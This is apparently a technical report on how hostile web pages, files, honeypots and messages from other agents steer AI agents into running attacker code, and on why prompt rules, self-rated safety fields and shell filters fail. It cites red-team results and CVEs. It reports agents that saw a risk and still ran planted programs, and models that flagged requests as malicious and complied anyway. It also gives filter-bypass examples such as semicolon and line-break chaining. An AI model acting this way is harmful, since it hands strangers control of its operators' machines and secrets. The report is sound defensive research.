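A research agent has to open web pages, and an agent that tests a company's security has to examine whatever the company's servers return. The owner of the page or server controls that text and may be hostile. Security testing is especially awkward because the agent is looking for unusual files, exposed passwords and flawed programs, all of which a target can plant.

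*ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands*, from the security blog Embrace The Red, reports a 2025 demonstration on OpenHands, a popular coding agent from All Hands AI. Untrusted text, such as text from a website, could get the agent to download malware, run it and connect the machine to an attacker-controlled server. Embrace The Red shared the working exploit with All Hands AI.

According to *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, a post on the blog Embrace The Red, Cognition acknowledged a report of a vulnerability in its coding agent, Devin, within days of receiving it on 6 April 2025. More than 120 days later, the company had still not answered questions about a fix, and the blog published its findings.

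The most detailed results for this channel concern ARTEX, an open-source agent for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The operator gives ARTEX a target, a planner divides up the work, and worker agents run scanners and shell commands. *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (The Hacker News, 2026) cites an FBI warning from November 2026 that criminals had used ARTEX against organisations worldwide since at least August. On 28 November, two security companies independently published ways for a target to run code inside the tool.

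One of the companies, NebuSec, built seven honeypots, which are decoy systems meant to be attacked. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) reports that NebuSec first tested six of them against ARTEX version 0.3.15 with its default settings, running each honeypot three times with DeepSeek and three times with GPT-5.6. The honeypots ran NebuSec's code in ARTEX's container in 33 of the 36 runs, mostly within three minutes. NebuSec counted a run as a success only if it could complete four separate tasks inside the container. It then used what it had learned to build the seventh honeypot, which succeeded in all eight of its runs.

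The successful honeypots relied on steps that a penetration tester would normally take, rather than on orders to the model. In one, a standard tool had a flaw that let the target's data run as code. Others supplied files in formats that can run code when Python loads them. In the rest, the agent was looking for working credentials and had to run a program from the target to get them. NebuSec says that the agent recognised the risk in those cases and ran the program anyway. NebuSec also planted eight direct prompt injections. The Hacker News reports that the agent downloaded seven of them and followed none, and that 17 attempts at command injection also failed.

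The 92 per cent success rate applies only to these honeypots. NebuSec chose the scenarios, and the two models had different tasks, so the results don't fairly compare DeepSeek with GPT-5.6. They do show that a model can refuse every direct instruction from a target and still run the target's code while carrying out its task.

The other company, Baldur Security, did succeed with prompt injection. In *ARTEX, go hack yourself*, Joensen (2026) describes running ARTEX with the model GLM-5.3 against Baldur's own website. The agent inspected a script from the site, suspected a trap and refused to run it. After Joensen changed what the site returned, the agent ran the code and gave him a shell in ARTEX's container. He documents only one successful run, so it is unclear how often the attack would work. Still, the run shows that an early refusal may not last, because the agent keeps reading new text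 from the same target.

ARTEX's design made the consequences worse in both tests. The workers, their shell commands and the control panel all ran in one container, which also held the operator's secrets. Joensen found he could read those secrets, shut down the panel and forge login tokens. Running each task in a separate container with no credentials would have prevented most of this. Neither company demonstrated an escape from the container to its host machine.

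A third team, Café Security Research, reviewed ARTEX's source code without running it. The Hacker News reports that the team found ARTEX skips, for every agent, the approval step built into its underlying engine. ARTEX also enforces the limits of an assignment only on its own records, not on the commands its agents run.

No vendor can fix every copy. According to the FBI alert that David cites, the original developer removed the ARTEX repository in October 2026, but the tool continues to spread through modified copies and a commercial version. A defender could use these flaws against an intruder's copy, but NebuSec warns that unauthorised hacking back is illegal in many jurisdictions.

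### Other agents

Developers often divide a job between several agents. One might search a company's documents while another runs commands, with the harness passing messages between them. For this to work, the second agent has to act on the first one's requests. An outsider who plants text in a document may therefore reach an agent that never opens it.

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, compared this channel with two others. They built agents with access to a terminal and tested them with 18 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. In the first set-up, the malicious text was in the user's prompt. In the second, a well-meaning user asked a question and the agent retrieved a document with the malicious text hidden in it. In the third, the instruction was also hidden in a document, but the agent that read it passed the request to a second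 agent, which had the terminal. The attack succeeded if the agent installed and ran malware that connected to the researchers' machine.

| Source of the malicious request | Models that ran the malware at least once |
|---|---|
| The user's prompt | 17 of 18 |
| A retrieved document | 15 of 18 |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 |

The researchers tried six versions of the malicious text on each model and counted a model as vulnerable if any of them worked. This is a reasonable way to model a persistent attacker, but it gives higher numbers than a single attempt would. When the text was in a retrieved document, the most effective version worked on 14 of the 18 models (about 78 per cent). When it came in a request from another agent, one version worked on all 18, so the result would be the same if the researchers had tried only that version.

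Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 resisted the hidden instructions in documents but ran the malware when the request came from another agent. Lupinacci and colleagues kept the agents' structure the same across the set-ups so that trust between agents would be the only relevant difference. They conclude that models treat other agents as trustworthy and apply looser safety standards to their requests.

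Trust is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't fully isolate it. The second agent's system prompt said that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations, which may have made compliance seem like its assigned job. The second agent also received the request from another agent, whereas an agent reading a document had context showing that the instruction came from the document and had little to do with the user's question. The loss of this context, more than any special trust in other agents, may explain the difference. The result is worrying for system designers under either explanation, because passing a request through another agent removed a protection that some models otherwise had.

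The user would have had little chance of noticing, because in both set-ups with hidden instructions every model answered the user's question correctly, including those that also ran the malware. In the tests with direct prompts, five models identified the request as malicious and carried it out anyway.

The study made the attacks somewhat easier than they might be in practice. Lupinacci and colleagues placed the whole malicious instruction in one passage so that the agent would be more likely to retrieve it. They also kept the system prompts short, asking the agents only to work "efficiently and securely", to test the models' own resistance. The percentages describe 2025 models under those conditions. Many of the study's malicious messages were blunt orders, and in 2026 ARTEX's agents followed none of NebuSec's eight direct injections. This is only weak evidence of improvement because the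 two tests used different prompts and harnesses. NebuSec also did not test requests from one agent to another.

### Evidence from attacks in the wild

Researchers staged all the attacks described so far. There is less evidence about real outsiders steering agents into running commands, and much of it is second-hand or ambiguous.

One clear attempt came in 2026, when the maintainer of jqwik, a tool people used for testing Java software, added an instruction telling AI coding agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. The AI Now Institute, citing a report in *Ars Technica*, says that Claude Code detected and stopped it but other agents did not. It is unclear whether any user lost files. The instruction was for one destructive action and did not let the maintainer run code of his choosing on other people's machines.

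The security company Tenet may have come closer to a large real-world case. The AI Now Institute cites a June 2026 report in which Tenet took over coding agents with fake error reports, which reached the agents through the tool-result channel. According to its title, one fake bug report hijacked the agent of a $250 billion company, followed by more than 100 others. If the title is accurate, outsiders have made agents at real companies act for them, although these outsiders were researchers, not criminals.

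The evidence is harder to interpret for Cline, an open-source coding agent whose developers published a security advisory in February 2026. *Claude Code transcript* (2026) records a user asking Claude Code to find out who had pushed a malicious commit. The user later pointed out that a web address in the evidence might have come from a researcher's blog post about the attack technique rather than from the intruder. Claude Code had collected two such addresses and had to recheck where each came from. The commit is good evidence of an intrusion, but an investigation with such confused sourcing is a poor basis for deciding whether the intruder steered an agent.

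Attackers have tried prompt injection against live systems. Pillar Security's *Caught in the Wild Real Attack Traffic Targeting Exposed Clawdbot Gateways* reports on a honeypot that imitated Clawdbot, a personal AI agent that people run on their own machines and that its developers later renamed Moltbot. The first probes arrived within minutes, and some included prompt injections. The more sophisticated attackers ignored the model and tried to run commands by connecting directly to the program that controls the agent, which did not require a login by default until late January 2026. Because the target was a decoy, these attempts show what attackers were interested in but not how often they succeeded against real users.

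Criminals have also exploited agent software without any sign that they steered a model. Datadog's *N4D Mesh Controller* (2026) describes an active malware campaign that breaks into Linux machines through exposed MCP servers and many other internet-facing services, then steals credentials and spreads to other systems. The criminals who used ARTEX to break into banks were instructing their own agent. Neither case is RCE by proxy, and counting them as such would make the evidence for it look much stronger than it is.

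## Why instructions in the prompt do not limit the commands

Many developers try to control an agent's commands by adding a rule to its system message, such as "only run read-only commands". This usually helps. The model requests fewer commands that change or delete files, and in ordinary use it may never request one. But the rule has no effect on the harness, as a simplified agent shows:

```python
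rules = "Only run read-only commands."
reply = model.generate(rules + task + file_text)
run_in_shell(reply.command)
```

The second line includes the rule in the model's input. The third line passes the model's command to a shell and would work the same way if the developer deleted the rule.

### Lowering a probability and removing a possibility

For any prompt, every possible command has some probability of appearing in the model's reply. An instruction in the prompt changes these probabilities, but not which commands the harness will run. With a general shell tool, the harness will run any command that the agent's account has permission to run.

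A good instruction in the prompt can make a harmful command extremely unlikely, but a stranger's text in the same prompt can make that command likely, even if it never appeared in the developer's tests. Language models write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and in principle they give every token at least a tiny chance of coming next. Many services drop the least likely tokens before picking one, so some commands can't appear in reply to a particular prompt. But which tokens are dropped depends on the prompt, so added text can make those commands possible.

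The argument-list version of the log counter does limit which program can run, because its handler always starts `grep`, whatever the model writes. A check in ordinary code can also limit the commands a shell tool runs, if it correctly recognises the ones the developer wants to block.

In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) built a web application in which a model calls tools, then tried to make its server send web requests it should not send. They ran five attack scenarios on seven models. The application stayed the same, but the models differed substantially in how often they complied with the attacks. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the vulnerability is in the application's architecture, while the chance of exploiting it depends strongly on the model. Switching to a more resistant model would reduce the number of successful attacks,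 but the application would still send any request the model specified.

### How the rule can fail

The developer's rule and the stranger's text reach the model by the same route. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Exploit Tool Invocation Prompt for Tool Behavior Hijacking in LLM-Based Agentic System*, write an agent's full prompt like this:

```
p_exec = p_system || p_user || p_assistant || p_contextual
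```

The symbol `||` means joining texts end to end. The system part holds the developer's rules and the tool descriptions, the user part holds the request, and the assistant part holds the model's previous response. The contextual part holds supporting material, including tool results. The model receives all four parts as a single stream of tokens.

Harnesses put markers between the parts of the prompt, and models are trained to treat the parts differently. But the markers are tokens in the same stream as the text they separate, and nothing forces the model to keep the parts separate. An argument list, by contrast, keeps its items separate whatever text they contain. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Google DeepMind as acknowledging that models sometimes struggle to distinguish users' instructions from manipulative commands in the data they retrieve.

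Liu and colleagues point out that different prompts can yield the same code, which makes it difficult to block requests by listing them in the rule or filtering them out before the model reads them. A user could ask how many lines a log file has, ask for a row count, or write the question in French, and the model could answer all three with `wc -l app.log`. A filter on the wording has to recognise every such request, including ones spread over several messages or phrased as part of a larger job. Checking the command instead requires recognising only the resulting code. This can also be hard, because different commands can have the same effect, but the check at least examines the text that will run.

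Testing can't prove that the model will always follow the rule, because the developer can't try every input. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10^470 different texts of 100 tokens. Conventional programs also accept more inputs than anyone could try, but a programmer can often read the code and show that a whole class of inputs leads to the same safe result. Liu and colleagues observe that developers can't accurately predict how a model will respond to a wide range of prompts. A thousand successful tests show only that the rule works on similar prompts, and an attacker will look for different ones.

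The rule may also fail without the model disobeying it. If a user asks a "read-only" agent to run a project's tests, it is unclear whether the rule allows it. The user only wants to read the results, but tests often write temporary files and can execute any code in the project. In the AI Now Institute's Friendly Fire study, the agents had classified the planted program as safe before running it. A rule against unsafe programs would probably have made little difference, because the agents would still have judged the program safe.

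### What happens over many attempts

Suppose each attempt to make an agent run a harmful command succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If an agent resists 99 per cent of attacks (p = 0.01), an attacker who makes 100 attempts (n = 100) has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

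| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

When p is small, the attacker's overall chance of success depends almost entirely on p multiplied by n. If a better model or a better rule makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same overall chance. That may stop someone who types each attempt by hand, but software can make thousands of attempts with little effort.

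Real attempts are rarely independent. In the extreme case, an attacker sends the same text 100 times to an agent that always responds in the same way, and the last 99 attempts add nothing. More often, some agents or tasks are easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 2 per cent of the time on half of all agents and never works on the other half. The average success rate is still 1 per cent, but 100 attempts against a randomly chosen agent have only a 43 per cent chance of success, and more attempts can never raise that above 50 per cent. Whenever the success rate varies between targets, applying the formula to the average overstates the chance of breaking into a randomly chosen target.

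An adaptive attacker, who learns from failures, pushes the figure the other way. The general formula gives each attempt its own probability:

```
1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)
```

Here p₂ is the chance that the second attempt succeeds if the first has failed, and so on. If the success rate is 1 per cent for each of the first 20 attempts and 5 per cent for each of the next 80, because the attacker has found a more promising approach, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is almost 99 per cent.

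Account blocking limits n, the number of attempts. If a service notices failed attempts and closes an account after ten, an attacker with a 1 per cent chance per attempt has a 9.6 per cent chance of succeeding. If the attacker can open ten accounts, the chance is back to 63 per cent. Blocking does much less against indirect injection, because the attacker may not have an account with the service. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives an example in which someone sends the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes and waits for agents to summarise it. With a 1 per cent success rate, the attacker can expect ten successes. If the attempts are dependent, the average is still ten, but most such emails may achieve nothing while a few compromise hundreds of agents.

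### When the model judges its own command

Some harnesses have the model rate the safety of its own commands, so that users don't have to approve every harmless one. A tool call might look like this:

```json
{"command": "ls *.py", "read_only": true}
```

If `read_only` is true, the harness runs the command immediately; otherwise, it asks the user for approval. But the model writes both the command and the `read_only` value from the same prompt, so text that leads it to request a harmful command may also lead it to label the command read-only. The harness can check that the value is a boolean, but not that it is correct. Xie and colleagues studied coding agents with such approval fields and showed that an attacker who influences the model can also influence its safety verdict.

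Having the model label its own commands as safe or harmful may add little protection. If it outputs a harmful command in 1 per cent of attacks and mislabels 1 per cent of such commands, the combined failure rate is 1 in 10,000 only if the errors are unrelated. If the text that causes the harmful command also causes the wrong label, the rate could be close to 1 in 100. A separate model that receives only the user's request and the proposed command should do better, because it doesn't process the attacker's web page. However, the attacker may still have shaped the command it checks. The AI classifiers in the Friendly Fire study did not stop the planted program.

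A harness can safely use the model's verdict on whether a command is risky if that verdict can only add a check. For example, the harness could always ask the user about commands outside a short approved list, and also ask about a listed command when the model marks it as risky. An attacker who falsified the verdict could prevent the question about a listed command, but the harness would still ask about every unlisted one.

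### Training, classifiers and warnings in tool descriptions

Training a model to resist attacks works better than adding a single sentence to the system message. AI companies train models to rank instructions by their source. Typically, the developer's rules take priority over the user's requests, and the model treats tool results as information rather than instructions. In adversarial training, which Google lists among its defences for Gemini, the model practises on attacks and learns to resist them. This training still relies on the markers in the token stream that an attacker tries to get around, but a well-trained model follows them much more consistently.

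Injection classifiers are separate models that look for attacks. In many of its products, Anthropic runs classifiers it calls probes, which inspect tool results and flag text that looks like an injected instruction before the main model acts on it. Claude Code's auto mode, now the default, adds a second classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both independently, because one checks the model's input and the other its output. Separate checks are better than asking the model to judge itself, but some attacks that look ordinary, such as NVIDIA's pull request that added a dependency, may get past both.

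Warnings can also go into the tool descriptions. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, propose this for cases where the server's code is hard to repair. They found that only 7 per cent of 1,856 tools from 100 MCP servers had any security guidance in their descriptions. Server flaws took 37 days to fix on average, and 4 of the 41 fixes they examined left the flaw exploitable. An operator who can't wait for a fix, or doesn't trust one, could change a description in minutes.

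SPELLSMITH, a system by Shi and colleagues, works in three steps. First, it uses a tool's name, description and parameters to estimate what could go wrong, without looking at the handler. It then rewrites the description to state the tool's sensitive capability, the parameters that may carry untrusted text, the likely types of flaw, and the requests that the model should refuse. Finally, in a step called reflection, it prompts the model before each call to reconsider whether the call fits the user's intent and whether the arguments are safe.

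They tested the system with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 792 malicious prompts based on real flaws in MCP servers. Each figure below is the share of those prompts that succeeded at least once:

| Warning in the tool description | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.89% | 3.16% |
| General warning about this type of flaw | 28.41% | 1.52% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 12.75% | 0.51% |
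| Warning about the risk SPELLSMITH identified | 9.09% | 0.13% |

The last figure is one prompt out of 792, an impressive result for a defence that changes no server code. Reflection alone achieves most of this result, even though the model is reviewing its own call.

The most puzzling result is in the row for the wrong flaw, where an incorrect warning worked almost as well as a correct one and better than a general warning that was true. A specific warning may make the model more cautious about every request. If so, the model might also refuse legitimate ones, but Shi and colleagues report no results for harmless tasks. They also used a fixed set of prompts, and an attacker who knew about the warnings and the reflection step would write different ones. Their threat model covers malicious text in user input but not untrustworthy MCP servers, so the results don't show how well the defence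 would work against an instruction hidden in a tool result. The defence also leaves the vulnerable handler in place, and the handler will still run any harmful argument that the model passes to it.

### Injection results from 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 system card has the most detailed recent figures. One set comes from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers. Its 37 scenarios cover coding, other tools, and computer use (operating a graphical interface). Gray Swan chose the 1,804 attacks from its public competitions because they worked on many models. An attack succeeds if the agent takes a harmful action, such as leaking private data or compromising a system.

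Claude Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's newest public model, failed in 0.1 per cent of cases when the attacker had one attempt, 0.7 per cent with 10 attempts and 1.0 per cent with 15. In coding alone, it failed in 0.3 per cent of cases with 15 attempts. The failure rate of Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model, rose from 0.4 per cent with one attempt to 4.8 per cent with 15, slightly less than the 5.8 per cent expected if the attempts were independent. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection probes but with their standard misuse classifiers.

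The best model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2 per cent with 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24 and 53 per cent. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. The comparison is therefore approximate, and it comes from a company with an interest in the result.

A fixed collection of attacks also goes out of date. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 failed in 2.0 per cent of cases after 15 attempts on an earlier version of the same benchmark. Gray Swan then added newer attacks and scenarios, and the figure rose to 4.8 per cent. In the new test, Anthropic also handed some requests to an older model, as it does in practice, so the newer attacks may not explain the whole increase.

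Anthropic therefore also uses Shade, a program from Gray Swan that improves its attacks through search and reinforcement learning. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the same scenarios against newer ones, with 200 attempts at each. A stronger version trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the percentage of all attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All four models had extended thinking turned on.

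| Model | Earlier attacker | Earlier attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 2.42% (20) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

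The probes reduced Opus 5's failures against the stronger attacker from 91 per cent of attempts to 18 per cent. But the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario, and one success may be enough to run code on the machine.

Real attempts are also far from independent. With probes, the earlier attacker succeeded in 2.05 per cent of its attempts against Fable 5.1. If those attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed in every scenario, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken about 39 of the 40. They broke 18, so the successes must have been concentrated in the easier scenarios.

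A low failure rate may not last against a better-trained attacker. Opus 5's failure rate rose from 2.68 per cent to 90.93 per cent on the same scenarios, so the first figure depended as much on the attacker as on Opus 5. Results of zero should be treated with caution for the same reason. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment without any safeguards. In a graphical interface, according to the same report, its failure rate was 17.8 per cent on a single attempt and rose to 78.6 per cent by the 200th, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards.

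Fable 5.1's row is harder to interpret because Anthropic's cyber classifier redirects suspicious requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64 per cent of the requests, and all the successful attacks were against it. None of the attacks succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the classifier had already redirected the requests that looked most like cyberattacks. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

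Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive and doesn't expect the real world to look like it, because attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are targeting and repeated attempts make detection more likely. These percentages do not predict how often customers will suffer an attack. The assumption about attackers' knowledge is weaker for a popular coding agent, though, since an attacker can install it and practise in private, much as NebuSec did with ARTEX. The coding results also include the probes but not the second classifier in auto mode, so Claude Code's default setting may do better than the table suggests.

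In a browser test with auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. By a standard rule of thumb, after zero failures in N independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/N. Attempts within a scenario are probably related, so it is safer to set N to 110, the number of scenarios, which gives an upper limit of about 2.7 per cent. This limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, which Anthropic developed against an older model, Opus 4.7.

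OpenAI's figures for its GPT-5.6 models also show a difference between direct and indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that an August 2026 update to the system card used GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. Direct attacks succeeded against the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05 per cent of the time. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against Sol, 3.32 per cent against the cheaper Terra and 2.94 per cent against Luna, the fastest of the three. These rates are averages per attempt, so 18 independent indirect attempts against Sol would give an attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

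The type of tool also seems to affect how well a model resists injection. The security company NeuralTrust, discussing the original June system card, reports that Sol scored a perfect 1.000 for injection robustness with connectors but 0.910 with function calling. The lower score is probably more relevant when a model has shell access through function calling.

These percentages measure how often agents followed injected instructions, many of which had nothing to do with running code, so they are not rates of RCE by proxy. The tests also leave out attacks that contain no instructions, such as NebuSec's honeypots, where running hostile code looked like part of the job. A model with a perfect injection score could still be vulnerable to those attacks.

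These measures are most useful when an occasional failure is tolerable. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 hostile documents in a year, and better training and classifiers reduce the success rate from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The expected number of successful attacks falls from 50 to 5. Five is tolerable if the operator only has to spend an hour rebuilding an empty container after each one, but far too many if each one gives a stranger the company's production database. Even a rate ten times lower would mean losing the database once every two years on average. An operator cannot promise that the agent is unable to run a particular command while any attacks succeed, and a measured success rate of zero supports that promise only for the attacks tested. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder notes. Google DeepMind, in a statement quoted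 by The Hacker News, calls for defences at every layer, from the model through the application to the hardware it runs on.

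## Checks on the command: allowlists, filters and human approval

The harness can refuse to run a command that the model requests. The check is ordinary code, so no wording in the prompt can change its rules. However, it has to work out from the command's text what the shell and the program will do, and agent developers have repeatedly got this wrong. Many harnesses therefore also ask a person to approve commands that the code doesn't clearly allow.

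### Allowlists, denylists and patterns

The simplest check compares the program's name with a list. An allowlist names the programs that may run, and a denylist names those that may not. If the model requests a program that the developer never thought about, an allowlist blocks it and a denylist lets it run. A harness can also compare the whole command with a set of patterns. This allows finer rules, such as blocking the deletion of a system folder but not of a temporary file.

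Some harnesses combine several checks. AG2 says that AG2 Classic, the older version of its open-source framework for building agents, follows a fixed order. It checks the program's name against the allowlist and then the denylist, compares the command with a set of dangerous patterns, checks any file paths, and then runs the command. The 20 default patterns cover destructive actions such as wiping a disk, deleting system folders and overwriting a few important files. None covers downloading a program or reading someone's passwords, so the patterns protect better against an agent's accidents than against an attacker.

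One configuration that AG2 recommends allows `python` and denies `rm`, the standard command for deleting files. Python can also delete files, so denying `rm` adds little protection.

Pydantic's *Shell*, the documentation for a similar tool, calls the tool's allowlist "a guardrail against accidents, not a security boundary". The tool checks only the first word of the command, but permitted programs such as `python`, `git` and `make` can start any other program. If the developer sets no allowlist, the tool uses a denylist of ten destructive programs. When the tool rejects a command, it tells the model, which can then try a different one. This helps if the model made a mistake, but it also gives a model under an attacker's influence several attempts to get past the filter within one task.

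### When the filter and the shell disagree

A filter usually reads the text that the model wrote. The shell then rewrites that text before running anything, so the filter may approve one command and the shell run another. A short example in Python has this flaw:

```python
allowed = {"ls", "grep", "wc"}
words = shlex.split(command)
if words[0] in allowed:
    subprocess.run(command, shell=True)
```

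The second line splits the command into words, and the third checks the first word. If the model requests `ls docs ; date`, the first word is `ls`, so the command passes. The last line then gives the original text to a shell, which treats the semicolon as a separator and also runs `date`, a program that isn't on the list. The developer can repair this by running the words that the code checked:

```python
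    subprocess.run(words)
```

Now `ls` receives `docs`, `;` and `date` as the names of three things to list, and reports that it can't find the last two.

A filter that checks a command's raw text for file names can miss a file the command will read. Suppose a harness blocks any command that contains `notes.txt`. The command `wc -l *.txt` gets through, but the shell expands the pattern to include that file. A filter on raw text can also be too strict. If it rejects every semicolon, a user can't search a log for a phrase that contains one, even though the shell treats a semicolon inside quotation marks as ordinary text.

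Network-AI, a program that coordinates several agents, had essentially the same flaw as the Python example. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-54051 Detail*, published in July 2026, its allowlist compared patterns with the whole command, which a shell then ran. An entry meant to allow any use of `git` therefore also allowed `git` followed by a separator and any other command. In the project's threat model, this allowlist was the main control against a compromised agent. Version 5.9.1 rejects special characters outside quotation marks, splits the command into an argument list and runs it without a shell.

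A related flaw in AG2's newer software became public in November 2026. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-113663* (2026), which reproduces the public CVE database entry, reports that a filter in the ShellAdapter component did not block line-break characters. A shell treats a line break as the end of one command and the start of the next, so an attacker could add commands after one that the filter had accepted. The flaw affects versions from 0.13.2 until 1.1.1, which fixes it. GitHub, which assigned the CVE number, rated the severity 8.8 out of 10, and OffSeq had no record of anyone exploiting the flaw as of 5 November. The entry also lists the older `autogen` package as affected through version 0.14.1, with no fixed version, so people who still use it may have to switch.

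Adding line breaks to the list of blocked characters would stop this attack, but AG2's *Sandbox Shell Tool* describes a more thorough approach. When a developer turns on any of the tool's filters, the tool splits the command into words once, checks that exact argument list and runs it without a shell, so nothing can rewrite the command after the check. Without a shell, the model can't feed one program's output into another, use variables or write `*.py` to mean every Python file. If the developer turns on no filters, the tool still passes commands to a shell with its full syntax.

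Other projects have relied on filters that recognise bad commands. In March 2026, the CERT Coordination Center's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* described a flaw in ModelScope's agent framework, which checked commands against a denylist of patterns. The centre calls such filtering inherently fragile because the same command can take many forms. An attacker who got past the filter could run commands with the agent's privileges. SecurityWeek reports that MS-Agent put commands through six layers of validation before running them. When the centre published its note, about six weeks after first contacting ModelScope, the company had provided neither a statement nor a patch.

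The problem also occurs with PowerShell, the standard command shell on Windows. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-53836 (GCVE-0-2026-53836)* (2026) records that PowerShell accepts shortened names for one of its options and that the parser in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, did not recognise all of them. A logged-in operator could therefore run PowerShell commands that OpenClaw's allowlist should have stopped. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.5.12.

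A filter that imitates a shell has to match every detail of its behaviour, and each mismatch can look like a separate bug. *CVE-2026-19243* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes a flaw in the shell allowlist of nanobot, another open-source agent. The developers had received five reports and traced them all to one root cause.

### The GuardFall survey

*GuardFall*, a June 2026 survey by the security company Adversa AI, examines how eleven popular open-source agents check their commands. The researchers found each agent's filter in its source code and tested it with commands that a shell would turn into something the filter was supposed to stop. They then ran vulnerable agents with Claude Sonnet 4.6, put instructions in material the agents would read, such as a project's documentation or an MCP server's reply, and checked whether a marker file changed. They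 found ten of the eleven agents exploitable in at least one documented configuration.

| Protection | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns compared with the raw text | Hermes Agent, opencode, Goose | Almost every test command passed, including 16 of 16 for opencode and 22 of 23 for Goose |
| Command split into words before the comparison | Cline (optional filter), Roo Code | 2 of 13 passed for Cline and 4 of 18 for Roo Code |
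| No filter; a person approves commands | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No protection once the user turns on automatic approval |
| Commands run in a container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | The host was safe until the operator chose to run commands directly on it |
| Five-step check | Continue | None of 21 ran without approval |

The headline figure combines several different problems. Filters did poorly, since five of the six agents in the table that had one let some of the test commands through. One of those five filters was optional. Three other agents had no filter, and the two that used containers protected the host in their default settings.

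Longer lists of patterns did not help much. Hermes Agent had about 30 patterns and still failed all five types of test, because the shell rewrote the command text after the filter had checked it against the patterns. Adding an allowlist helped more. Cline's filter let through 8 of its 13 test commands with only a denylist, and 2 with an allowlist as well.

According to Adversa AI, a successful attack on a running agent requires two conditions. First, the model has to write the harmful command. Sonnet 4.6 refused to do this when asked directly, but did it when the command looked like part of a routine task. Second, the agent has to be running commands without a person's approval or outside its usual container. This is often the case in automated build systems, where nobody is present to approve commands. The live tests used only one model, so they don't show how often a different model would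 write the command.

Continue, a coding assistant that runs inside code editors, was the exception. It checks a command in five steps:

1. It splits the command into words as a shell would, which removes the quotation marks.
2. If the command contains a variable, it asks the user, because the variable's value could change the command.
3. If one command's output forms part of another, it checks the inner command too, and is at least as strict with the whole as with the part.
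4. If the command feeds text into a shell or another interpreter, it asks the user.
5. It blocks commands on a list of destructive ones, even if the user's settings would allow them.

Continue works out what the shell will do when it can and prompts the user when it can't, so it doesn't need to predict the value of every variable. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but much of the protection then depends on the user's answer.

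In tests of the whole program, Continue's default mode blocked or asked about all 24 harmful commands. Its command-line version has an automatic mode that skips the questions, and in that mode 18 of the 24 ran or would have run. The other six were on the list of commands that Continue always blocks. Adversa AI calls Continue's design sound, but also reports that it misses some nested commands and many programs' less common options, so it would be safer to call the design much better than the others.

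Adversa AI estimates that an experienced engineer could reproduce the design in two days. It also recommends that developers run a set of test commands against their filter before each release to catch code changes that reopen a gap.

### When a permitted program does more than expected

Even if the filter parses a command exactly as the operating system does, the permitted program may do something the developer didn't expect. Many command-line programs have options that write a file or start another program. Argument injection occurs when the model supplies a value that the program reads as an option instead of as data.

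In October 2025, Trail of Bits reported that it had achieved remote code execution on three popular agent platforms, which it did not name because disclosure was still under way. The platforms normally asked a person to approve risky commands, but the attacks used programs that could run without approval. Each attack needed only a single prompt.

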